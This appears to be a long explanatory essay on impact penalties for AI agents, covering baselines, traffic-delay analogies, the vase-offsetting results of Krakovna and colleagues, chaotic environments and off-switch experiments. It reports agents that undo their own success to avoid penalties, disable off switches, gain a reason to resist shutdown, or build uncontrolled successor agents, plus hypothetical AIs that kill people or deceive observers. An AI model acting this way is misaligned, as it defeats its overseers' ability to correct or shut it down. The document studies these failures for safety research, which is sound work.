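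Free flow is also fairly easy to measure. In *Selection of an Appropriate Reference Speed for the Calculation of Highway Performance*, Lan and Zhao (2025) compared several ways of choosing the baseline for Virginia's interstates. They recommended the speed that 85% of readings in low traffic don't exceed (the 85th percentile), because it gave consistent results. They didn't think the method was ready for smaller main roads, where traffic signals and junctions complicate the data.

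For comparisons, an unrealistic baseline may do no harm. Suppose the same trip takes $t_1$ minutes one year and $t_2$ the next, against a free-flow time of $t_f$. The change in delay is

$$(t_2 - t_f) - (t_1 - t_f) = t_2 - t_1$$

and the baseline cancels out. The daily 10 minutes cancelled in the same way when the agent in the earlier calculation chose between careful and reckless driving.

The choice of baseline does affect percentage changes. Delay rose from 54 hours in 2019 to 63 in 2024, an increase of 17%. If a lower baseline removed 27 hours from both figures, the increase would still be 9 hours, but it would be 33%. The institute's defence therefore works well for judging whether a commute has become slower, but poorly for estimating how much traffic costs the country. An impact penalty has the same weakness whenever an agent weighs the whole penalty against the reward for its task.

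### How much delay does one driver cause?

Delay is harder to divide between people than the harms on Krakovna's bus. Transport planners often estimate it with a curve from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

$$t = t_0\left(1 + 0.15\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4\right)$$

$t_0$ is the travel time on an empty road, $v$ is now the number of vehicles per hour instead of a speed, and $c$ is the road's capacity. Suppose a road has a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour, and the trip takes 10 minutes when the road is empty. If 2,000 drivers, including you, use it in an hour, then $v/c = 1$ and the trip takes 11.5 minutes.

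If the other 1,999 drivers stay at home, your trip takes 10 minutes and you save 1.5. If only one of them stays at home, you save

$$1.5 \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{1999}{2000}\right)^4\right) \approx 0.003 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 0.18 seconds. The same is true of each of the others. But 1,999 savings of 0.18 seconds add up to about 6 minutes, and you only lost 1.5 minutes in the first place.

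The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 6 minutes comes from treating every driver as the first to leave. Each of the 1,999 calculations removes one car from a full road, where a car makes the most difference because the curve gets steeper as the road fills up. If the drivers went home one after another, each departure would save you less time than the one before. The first thousand would save you about 84 seconds and the remaining 999 less than 6, which adds up to the correct total of 90 seconds.

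The factor of four is the exponent in the curve. Multiplying the number of drivers by the effect of one more driver gives

$$v \cdot \frac{dt}{dv} = 4 \times 0.15\,t_0\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4 = 4(t - t_0)$$

which is four times the delay. If delay rose in a straight line with traffic, the exponent would be 1 and the individual effects would add up to the joint effect.

When you join the road, you delay each of the other 1,999 drivers by 0.18 seconds, which adds up to the same 6 minutes. Economists call this total the marginal external cost, the cost that one more driver imposes on other people. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute values travel time at $24.01 per person-hour, so with one person in each car, your trip costs the others about $2.40.

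You have no reason to consider that cost when you decide whether to drive. If the trip is worth 15 minutes of your time, you'll go, because it takes you only 11.5 minutes, even though the full cost to you and everybody else is 17.5. A toll equal to the marginal external cost would keep you at home. As other drivers made the same choice, the road would speed up and the toll would fall, until the only drivers left were those whose trips were worth the full cost. The economically efficient baseline is the road at that point, which still has traffic and usually some delay.

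### Penalizing agents one at a time

Suppose a designer penalizes each of the 2,000 drivers for delaying the others, using a baseline in which only that driver stays home. Each driver's penalty is 6 minutes, so the penalties total 12,000 minutes. The actual total delay is 2,000 times 1.5 minutes, or 3,000 minutes.

The designer could make the penalties add up by dividing the 3,000 minutes equally, which gives each driver 1.5. But then the driver whose trip is worth 15 minutes goes anyway, because her 11.5-minute drive and the penalty total only 13. The 6-minute penalty gives her the right incentive, because the others would gain 6 minutes if she stayed at home, but it can't serve as her share of the total. On a congested road, no single figure can both influence each agent's choice correctly and account for what all the agents did together, so the designer has to choose between these purposes.

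The result also depends on how many agents the designer counts, even when the traffic is identical. If a single AI system drives the other 1,999 cars, its noop leaves them all parked, and the measure records a 90-second loss to you. If 1,999 separate systems drive them, each noop removes one car, and the recorded losses add up to 360 seconds.

Shah's objection therefore applies only to baselines that remove all the other drivers together. If a designer removes one driver at a time, the baseline road is still full, and driving at 120 mph is as impossible there as on the actual road. Each driver still causes a small loss every morning, so the penalty remains perpetual, but its size now reflects what that driver could change by staying home.

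Removing agents one at a time can also hide an effect completely. Suppose two lorries break down, one behind the other, on a single-lane road and hold you up for an hour. If you removed either lorry, the other would still block the road. Each lorry therefore causes no delay when measured against its individual baseline, although the two together delayed you by an hour.

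## Penalties that never end for an AI agent: the saved vase and chaotic environments

A single AI agent on a simulated board avoids most of the difficulties of the road, but an initial inaction baseline can still produce a perpetual penalty. This happens when the agent's task is to prevent something, because success leaves the world permanently different from the baseline. It also happens in chaotic environments, where any action soon leads to a different world.

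### Saving the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a board on which a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks when it falls off the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stand still.

In the baseline, nobody saves the vase. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode, and the agent can end that deviation by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. The agent keeps its reward of 50, because the reward function has no term for what happens to the vase afterwards.

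A made-up example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that only the vase counts, that an untouched vase breaks on step 6, and that the agent lifts it off on step 4. If the agent then stands still, it is penalized on every step from 4 to 20, or 17 times. If it puts the vase back on step 5, the vase breaks on step 7 and the world matches the baseline again, so the agent is penalized only three times.

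| Penalty per step | Leave the vase safe | Put it back | Never touch it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 0 | Put it back |
| 1 | 33 | 47 | 0 | Put it back |
| 5 | −35 | 35 | 0 | Put it back |
| 20 | −290 | −10 | 0 | Never touch it |

With a penalty of $p$ per step, putting the vase back beats leaving it safe by $14p$, which is positive however small $p$ is. Once $p$ exceeds about 16.7, the agent ignores the vase. The vase ends up broken either way, so the designer can't fix this by tuning the penalty. The reckless-driver problem was easier to fix because a middle range of weights gave the right result.

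The 20-step limit also keeps the total penalty down. If the episode never ended, a penalty of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ would add up to 100, twice the reward. Even an agent that could not put the vase back would then let it fall.

The same incentive would be much worse in a powerful system. The article *low impact*, from the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI that lowers the death rate and then kills enough people to bring it back up. In another example, an AI paints cars pink and then obscures people's vision so that nobody notices.

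### What the trained agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the vase board with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries by trial and error. They kept the setup of the sushi experiment, with 10,000 episodes, 20 runs and a choice of eight penalty weights. The agent began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and took no random actions in the last 1,000. They measured performance with a separate function that the agent never observed, which gave a score of 1 if the vase was safe and 0 if it was broken.

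An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, since it had no reason to go back to the belt. Every penalty with a starting-state baseline also did well, because the episode starts with a whole vase, and so did every penalty with a stepwise baseline. The initial inaction baseline gave these results:

| Deviation measure | Discounted ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) | Undiscounted ($\gamma_r = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Offsetting | Vase saved |
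| Relative reachability, truncated | Offsetting | Vase saved |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Offsetting | Offsetting |
| Attainable utility, truncated | Offsetting in some runs | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Offsetting | Not tested |

Searching over weights didn't fix the penalties that failed, which fits the arithmetic above. The agent loses nothing by walking back to the belt on this board, so even a very weak penalty gives it a reason to do so. The researchers attributed the mixed result for attainable utility to learning that hadn't settled, so it probably doesn't count in that measure's favor.

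Two undiscounted measures avoided this problem because, with $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability depends only on whether the agent can ever get to a state. While the vase is safe, the agent can still put it back and break it. It has lost no options relative to the baseline, so it incurs no penalty and has nothing to offset. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, reachability also depends on how long the agent takes to get to a state. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, the broken state has a reachability of 1 there. If the agent needs three steps to break the real vase, that state's reachability in the actual world is $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$. The loss is only 0.030, and averaging over all the states makes it smaller still, but it recurs at every step. Using an absolute difference brings the penalty back even without discounting, because it also counts the states the agent has gained access to, which here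 are those with an intact vase.

The agent escapes the penalty because it could still break the vase. But an undiscounted measure also ignores every other change the agent could reverse. A robot could pile all your furniture in the hall without penalty, as long as it could put the furniture back.

Offsetting also fails to end the penalty when the agent can't undo its success. An agent that makes an omelette can never make the eggs whole again, so an undiscounted measure penalizes it at every later step. The reward for the omelette has to cover all of those penalties.

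In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour on their own board. Agents with an initial inaction baseline saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back "to avoid continually incurring penalty". The length of the inaction rollouts made no difference once they were long enough to include the relevant events.

### When offsetting is useful

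Designers want some offsetting. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind can knock over a vase inside. The door stays shut in the initial inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close it on the way out.

Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each effect. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should close it afterward. Keeping the vase unbroken was the purpose of the other task, so the agent should leave it that way. An initial inaction baseline gives the agent the same reason to undo both effects.

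Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a recent change may do little harm, but reversing an old one can do a lot, because other people have made decisions that depend on it. If an AI built a bridge ten years ago, the initial inaction baseline still favours removing it, even if a town has since grown up on the far bank.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with inaction over those steps only. When that window ends, a new one starts from the current state of the world, so the bridge soon becomes part of the baseline. The agent could still offset its effects within a window, which they think may not be too bad. It would be bad in the vase example, because the agent needs only a few steps to break the vase.

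A baseline can also go out of date when nobody wants to undo anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's power over a person against how that person acts without the adviser. But people lose skills they don't use, so somebody who switches the adviser off after years of taking advice won't go back to acting as she did before. The paper keeps the baseline fixed forever and leaves its drift to future work.

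### Remedies for the saved vase

In 2020, Krakovna proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the reward. The agent gets the reward at every step on which the vase is off the belt, rather than once for taking it off, so the reward lasts as long as the penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 per step, keeping the vase off the belt from step 4 to step 20 earns $17 \times 0.5 = 8.5$. Putting it back on step 5 earns $1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, and ignoring the vase earns 0. The agent therefore saves the vase and stays put. If its task had involved opening a door, it would still have a reason to close the door.

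Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this:

- Finishing the task can have harmful consequences of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to outweigh them. Suppose the only place to put the vase blocks a fire exit, which adds 0.4 to the penalty. The agent still gains 0.1 at every step, so it leaves the exit blocked.
- Many tasks have no finished state to reward. A chemical plant, for example, earns its reward bit by bit for as long as it runs.
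- The agent acquires a reason to avoid shutdown. Under the original reward, an agent that has saved the vase has only penalties ahead of it and loses nothing if somebody ends the episode. Under the new one, it gains 0.5 for every step it keeps running.

Krakovna's other remedy was to restart the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, as in the example of the driver who parks at the office. On the vase board, the baseline restarts on step 4, when the vase is already off the belt. The vase stays there in the new baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone, and putting it back would now count as a deviation from the baseline.

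A restart also ends the penalty for anything else the agent has done, so if it broke something on its way to the belt, it is penalized only until the reward arrives. Krakovna therefore limited the method to tasks with infrequent rewards and no extra points for progress. An agent that earned a point for every step towards the belt would get a new baseline at every step, and that baseline would include the damage almost immediately. The method also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch damage that hasn't happened yet.

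Armstrong and Levinstein earlier suggested a way to exempt the intended result without changing the reward. In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice. If the advice makes the AI's owners rich, they announce a year later that it was good. The penalty then compares two worlds in which they make that announcement, one where the AI was turned on and one where it never was. For the comparison to make sense, success without the AI has to be possible. If a random choice among 1,000 stocks replaces the AI's advice, that choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being the best.

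For the vase, this means comparing the actual world with one in which someone else happened to save it. The vase is whole in both, so the agent has nothing to offset and doesn't need further rewards that would make it avoid shutdown. But the method only works for results that could plausibly have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that, in the version that exempts a message from the AI, the message itself could still be very dangerous.

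Lindner and colleagues propose that the designer use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find everything that follows from the goal. The designer would then keep the agent from interfering with those effects but leave it free to undo its other effects. They consider this an open problem for tasks without a distinct goal.

If the designer did this by exempting the goal's consequences from the penalty, the exemption could cover too much. In an example from *low impact*, an AI paints cars with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves. People noticing the color and the machines overrunning the planet are both consequences of the painting, so both would be exempt. The designer could exempt only the consequences that most ways of painting a car would have, which excludes the nanomachines. *Low impact* objects that an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should try especially hard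 to prevent a radiation leak, rather than aim for the amount that a typical shutdown releases.

### Any action changes the weather

All these remedies assume that the agent could match the baseline, which it can't do in a chaotic system. *Machine Learning for predicting chaotic systems* (Schötz, White and colleagues, 2024) explains that such systems depend sensitively on their initial conditions, which makes the weather, for example, hard to predict.

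Armstrong and Levinstein saw this as the fundamental challenge for any impact penalty. Their baseline is the world in which noise blocked the AI's start signal. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running, since otherwise their reactions would count as impact. But some particles will still move differently than in the baseline, and the differences will grow.

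A simple chaotic rule shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents some feature of the weather. Each day the number doubles and loses its whole-number part, so 0.8 doubles to 1.6 and becomes 0.6. The number starts at 0.2 without the AI, and heat from the AI's fan changes that to 0.2001.

| Day | AI never on | AI on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
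| 4 | 0.2000 | 0.2016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.2256 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.2000 | 0.6096 | 0.4096 |
| 14 | 0.8000 | 0.4384 | 0.3616 |
| 16 | 0.2000 | 0.7536 | 0.5536 |
| 18 | 0.8000 | 0.0144 | 0.7856 |
| 20 | 0.2000 | 0.0576 | 0.1424 |

The gap doubles daily until day 12, then fluctuates with no tendency to close, averaging about 0.3 in the long run. Being careful hardly helps. If the fan disturbed the air a thousand times less, the worlds would diverge only ten days later, because ten doublings multiply a gap by 1,024.

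If the penalty is the size of the gap, the total is about 27 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An AI that is on but idle still runs a fan, so idling also gets a penalty of about 27 if the baseline is that nobody switched the AI on. Every option then gets roughly the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice. *Low impact* describes this as maxing out the penalty. If a butterfly can change next year's hurricanes, an AI that creates a hurricane on purpose gets no larger a penalty than one that does something harmless.

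According to the article, the problem might not show up in training. A weak AI with a simple model of the world would predict that most of its actions change very little and would behave cautiously. A stronger AI might realize that everything it does changes the weather, and the penalty would stop restraining it just as it became dangerous.

In the other form of the initial inaction baseline, the AI is on but takes the noop at every step. This form gives idling no penalty and everything else a large one. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for doing its task carefully and 12 for doing it carelessly. Both get a penalty of 27 because of the weather, and the careless version gets 1 more for the harm it does.

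| Weight of the penalty | Do nothing | Act carefully | Act carelessly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0 | 7.3 | 9.2 | Act carelessly |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Act carelessly |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 0 | −57.5 | −58 | Do nothing |

The agent prefers careful to careless work only if $\beta$ is above 2, and prefers careful work to idleness only if $\beta$ is below about 0.37, so no weight satisfies both conditions. If the harm scored 10 instead of 1, any weight between 0.2 and 0.37 would work. Chaos therefore makes the penalty unworkable only when the harm is small compared with the noise.

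Armstrong and Levinstein describe how this could affect someone tuning a real system. You might start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually. After a million small reductions with no effect, the next could take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. The self-adjusting weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But adjusting the weight can't help the agent in the table, because it has no good setting.

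Lindner and colleagues think the problem depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. If only firing a weapon causes large changes, the penalty can safely discourage it, because the agent rarely needs to fire. But if moving around causes them, the penalty keeps the agent from doing anything useful.

People can amplify small differences too. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI research. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger alters the weather, which delays a couple by a few seconds, so they conceive a different child.

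A powerful agent might try to shrink the penalty by making the world less chaotic. *Low impact* describes an AI that has a series of tasks and uses the first to set up a weather-control system, so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. In a more extreme version, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything on the course it would have taken without the AI.

### Comparing coarse features

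Armstrong and Levinstein responded by proposing to describe the world less precisely. Nobody cares where each air molecule is, so they would compare millions or billions of broad features instead, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. The list has to leave out features tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but it can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

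If $V_w$ is the list of values that these features take in a world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $X$ means that the signal got through and switched the AI on, and $\neg X$ means that it didn't. The formula finds the list of values whose probability changes most depending on whether the AI is on.

Lindner and colleagues reply that coarse features don't make the world any less chaotic. The toy weather supports this, because a coarse feature only delays the point at which the difference appears. If you record only whether the number is above or below 0.5, the two worlds agree up to day 11. On day 12 one is at 0.2 and the other at 0.61, and they disagree on six of the nine days from day 12 to day 20.

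The formula also compares probabilities, which helps much more. Suppose we know only that the starting value lies between 0.15 and 0.25. After 20 doublings it could be almost anywhere, and the probability that it is below 0.5 is about 50% with or without the fan. The penalty for the weather therefore fades to almost nothing instead of lasting forever. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing this part of the proposal. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned it into a working method.

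The order of the calculation matters here. Naiff and Goel give a formula that takes the distance between the actual and baseline features and then averages it. Two numbers drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 differ by a third on average, even though they have the same distribution. Naiff and Goel's formula would therefore keep penalizing the fan, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's would not.

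Measuring impact with probabilities can also miss harm. *low impact* asks whether an AI could release a poison as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt. If a poison killed 100 extra people in a county of 100,000 where about 1,000 die each year, each person's chance of dying would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, so features that track individuals would barely change. The county's total would rise by more than three times its usual random variation (about 31 deaths), so a feature that tracks the total would catch this poison, but neither kind of feature would catch a poison that killed one person.

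Someone therefore has to choose the features with human concerns in mind. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that calculates that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

The penalty also depends on how well the AI can predict events. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and she beats Bob. They think this should count as low impact, because many small things could have changed the result. If the AI can't predict how breakfast affects his vote, it might put Alice's chance of winning at 50% whether or not it is turned on, so the penalty is zero. If it can predict his vote from his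 breakfast, serving apricots raises that estimate to 100%, and the same meal gets a penalty of 0.5.

An AI that could predict how a choice of breakfast would affect an election could use that choice to pick the winner, so the penalty might be welcome there. But as the AI's foresight improved, it could predict the effects of more and more ordinary actions, and the penalty would apply to those too. Lindner and colleagues expect an advanced AI to refine its own description of the world to make better predictions, so the designer would no longer control the choice of coarse features. They also advise against making the AI worse at forecasting, because it needs those forecasts to avoid doing harm.

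## When new options count as impact

In the empty-road problem, other drivers take away an option you would otherwise have. An agent can also create options that inaction would not have, and whether it is penalized for them depends on the deviation measure. A truncated difference ignores new options, but an absolute difference penalizes them, and with an initial inaction baseline that penalty can continue forever.

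### Clearing a blocked road

Suppose a tree has fallen across the road to town. A maintenance robot can drive to town in 15 minutes when the road is clear, but the detour takes 40. Clearing the tree would take the robot a full day, so the detour is quicker for any single trip. The robot spends day 1 clearing the tree, and the road stays open afterwards.

If being in town is the only goal and the discount factor is 0.99 per minute, as on the commute, the goal's reachability is $0.99^{15} \approx 0.860$ by the clear road and $0.99^{40} \approx 0.669$ by the detour. For opening the road, the truncated difference is $\max(0,\ 0.669 - 0.860) = 0$ and the absolute difference is 0.191. If the robot had instead felled a tree across an open road, both rules would give 0.191, so the absolute difference penalizes opening a road as much as closing one.

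The baseline determines how often the robot pays. With one step per day and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted totals are:

| Baseline and rule | Clear the road | Clear it, then put the tree back the next day | Block an open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction, absolute | 19.1 | 0.19 | 19.1 |
| Initial inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 | 19.1 |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Stepwise inaction, truncated | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

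Under the initial inaction baseline, the tree stays across the road permanently, so the gap of 0.191 recurs every day. If the council would have removed the tree on day 4, the penalty would stop then, at a total of about 0.57. Under the stepwise baseline, the road is clear in the baseline from day 2, so the robot receives the penalty only once.

With the penalty in the first row, the robot also has an incentive to put the tree back, as with the saved vase. If it earns a one-off reward of 10 for clearing the road and $\beta = 1$, it nets −9.1 by leaving the road open and 9.8 by putting the tree back. Truncation removes this incentive, but it doesn't change the penalty in the empty-road case, because the missing fast drive is a loss.

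### Why count gains at all?

Turner and colleagues admitted that penalizing gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at the right task. They were thinking of a designer who has written the wrong reward function and needs to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory instead, it stays on and can still pursue its goals. Staying on is a gain for almost every goal compared with being off, so a truncated difference ignores it, while an absolute difference penalizes it heavily.

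An absolute difference also penalizes an agent for switching itself off when nobody else was going to, because the agent loses the ability to achieve anything. The agent therefore has a reason to accept a shutdown but no reason to cause one, as Turner and colleagues wanted.

The same reasoning applies to power in general. Money or computing capacity helps with most goals, so an agent that acquires a lot of either raises many attainable utilities at once. Naiff and Goel consider it a bonus that the measure discourages an agent from amassing power or improving itself.

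Truncation has a further weakness with an initial inaction baseline if the agent avoids a shutdown that occurs in the baseline. After that shutdown, the agent's baseline attainable utility is zero for any goal that gives reward only while the agent is running. Its actions cannot lower its actual attainable utility below zero, so a truncated attainable-utility penalty would still be zero even if the agent smashed every vase in the building.

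### The off-switch tests

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a board that Turner and colleagues had designed. The episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables an off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalized only decreases disabled the switch, while the versions that penalized all differences did not.

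The researchers found that the pattern did not hold on a similar board from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warned that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does, and the cleared road is one such change.

The trade-off is sharper in the vase results. With an initial inaction baseline and no discounting, truncated relative reachability saved the vase but disabled the off switch, while the absolute version left the switch alone but broke the vase. Only undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, but it failed on a third board, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box in either direction incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route, which wedges the box in a corner.

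Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for the off switch because their method for calculating inaction rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, which this board is not. Turner and colleagues found that a planning agent with a stepwise baseline, an absolute difference and inaction rollouts did not disable the switch, and neither did the version with an initial inaction baseline. When they changed only the deviation rule, to penalize only decreases, the agent disabled the switch. The stepwise version with the absolute difference also passed their four other tests, including the one with the saved vase.

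The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. They thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. But in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the attainable-utility agent with this baseline disabled the switch, so the result seems to depend on details of the implementation.

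Counting gains also isn't enough if the comparison looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues had a simpler agent that learned without a model of the board. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing each goal as well as possible. But the best way to pursue most goals after waiting is to disable the switch on the next step, so the two options come out almost the same. For a goal that pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, they calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, when a comparison with shutdown would give

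$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.996} = 250$$

with their discount factor. The rollouts fix this by having the agent do nothing after either choice. It then stays on in one projection and is off in the other, and the penalty reflects the whole difference.

The example also depends on the tree taking a day to clear. If the robot could clear it in a minute, the baseline would include the option of clearing it and driving through. The robot would gain only that minute, so its penalty would be less than 0.01.

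An agent may also be able to get around the restraint on power. Naiff and Goel describe earlier work on agents that create other agents. If a penalty limits what the first agent can gain, that agent may be able to build a second one, outside its control, that gains the power instead. A limit on losses doesn't have this loophole. Both rules protect against losses, and the absolute difference also protects against gains, though less strongly.

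### Whose options count?

All these measures depend on what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about attainable utility and a later method by Krakovna and colleagues, and bases its own safety constraint on harm to recipients. On the blocked road, the robot's penalty for clearing the tree comes entirely from how much faster it could get to town, whether or not it ever goes. If it were unable to make the trip, it would receive no penalty for clearing the road or for blocking it, however many drivers were waiting behind the tree.

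If the measure used people's options instead of the agent's, clearing the tree would count as a gain for drivers, and disabling the off switch would count as a loss for the designers. A truncated difference would penalize only the loss, so there would be no need to count gains. But the agent would then need a good model of what other people can do, which is harder to learn than what it can do itself. Shah's example already uses your options rather than the other drivers', so this change wouldn't remove the daily loss on the empty road either.

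### The chemical plant

Neither rule depends on whether a change is good. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty must take this into account, and give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The plant can make its product by various reactions, which produce different waste and aren't all known in advance. The system receives a reward in proportion to its production rate and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant isn't operating. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic.

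Suppose one reaction releases 2 kg of toxic waste, another releases 5 kg of oxygen, and both earn a reward of 10. With a penalty of $\beta$ per kilogram, the toxic reaction scores $10 - 2\beta$ and the harmless one $10 - 5\beta$. The system chooses the toxic reaction at every positive $\beta$ up to 5 and shuts down the plant above 5, so no penalty weight makes it prefer the harmless reaction.

Counting each kilogram of poison as ten and each kilogram of oxygen as zero would solve this. The toxic reaction would net $10 - 20\beta$, and the harmless one would keep its full 10. But the designer would have to know in advance which products are dangerous, and impact penalties were meant to avoid the need for such a list. Relative reachability and attainable utility both allow a designer to weight some goals more than others, but choosing weights that work in every situation can go wrong in the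 same ways as writing the original reward function. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and leave it as an open problem.

Designers also want a penalty to allow unexpected benefits. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Truncation could remove that penalty, but the system would still have no incentive to capture the gas. To create one, the designer would have to reward the improvement, which requires judging which changes are improvements.

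Penalizing change in general makes sense if people have already arranged the world more or less as they like it. Lindner and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind these methods. A vase on a table fits it well, but a tree across a road doesn't, because nobody put it there on purpose.

### The future-task method

Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from that reason. Their method assumes that a second, unknown task will follow the current one, with every possible state equally likely to be its goal. The second task starts from whatever state the first one ends in, so an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. The agent earns an extra reward, which is larger the faster it could complete the possible second tasks.

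By itself, that reward leads to interference, because a future task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a second, hypothetical agent, which starts from the initial inaction baseline and heads for the same goal. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both would have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the hypothetical one needs $n'$, then in a deterministic environment the value of the task is

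$$V = \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min(\gamma^{n},\ \gamma^{n'})$$

On the blocked road, the robot that has cleared the tree needs 15 minutes to reach town and its counterpart needs 40. The value is $\min(0.860,\ 0.669) = 0.669$, the same as if the robot had left the tree in place, so the robot neither gains nor loses from the shorter drive. If the baseline had no route to town, $n'$ would be infinite and the value would be 0 whatever the robot did. A robot that blocked an open road would get 0.669 instead of 0.860, a loss of 0.191.

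These results come from a truncated difference, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability in the deterministic case. It should therefore share truncation's weakness. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the hypothetical agent can complete almost no future tasks, so the real agent loses almost nothing by disabling the off switch. None of the boards in the 2020 paper has an off switch, so this conclusion follows from the formula rather than an experiment.

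The method does limit the total cost of a gap that never closes. Until the current task ends, it multiplies the extra reward at each step by $1-\gamma$, the probability of the task ending there. A permanent gap of $d$ then adds up to

$$(1-\gamma)\,(d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots) = d$$

before the designer's overall weight is applied. For the robot that blocks the road, the total falls from 19.1 to 0.191. But the factor shrinks temporary gaps just as much, so ordinary traffic would still come out as worse than a crash.

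With a baseline, the exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference on any board where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. It ran out of memory on the largest board, which had three boxes and three coins. An approximation using neural networks ran there and caused about 1 side effect per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. On the sushi board, adding the baseline cut the approximate version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

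### Attainable utility in SafeLife

These boards are so small that an agent can learn about nearly every state. SafeLife, a set of larger test environments, was meant to be harder. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. About six months later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility in SafeLife.

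SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies based on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. Depending on the task, it earns a reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, and tends to destroy them when it completes the task quickly.

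A level can have billions of states, far too many for the random goals that had worked on small boards. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize that reward and another 3.9 million learning the real task, with a penalty for changing how much of the auxiliary reward it could obtain. At each step, the penalty compared the chosen action with doing nothing and counted gains and losses alike.

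Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those in a level that had run for the same time without interference. They therefore graded the agent against an initial inaction baseline, although they had trained it with a stepwise baseline. The grading couldn't cause offsetting, because the agent never received the score.

The table compares the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

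| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

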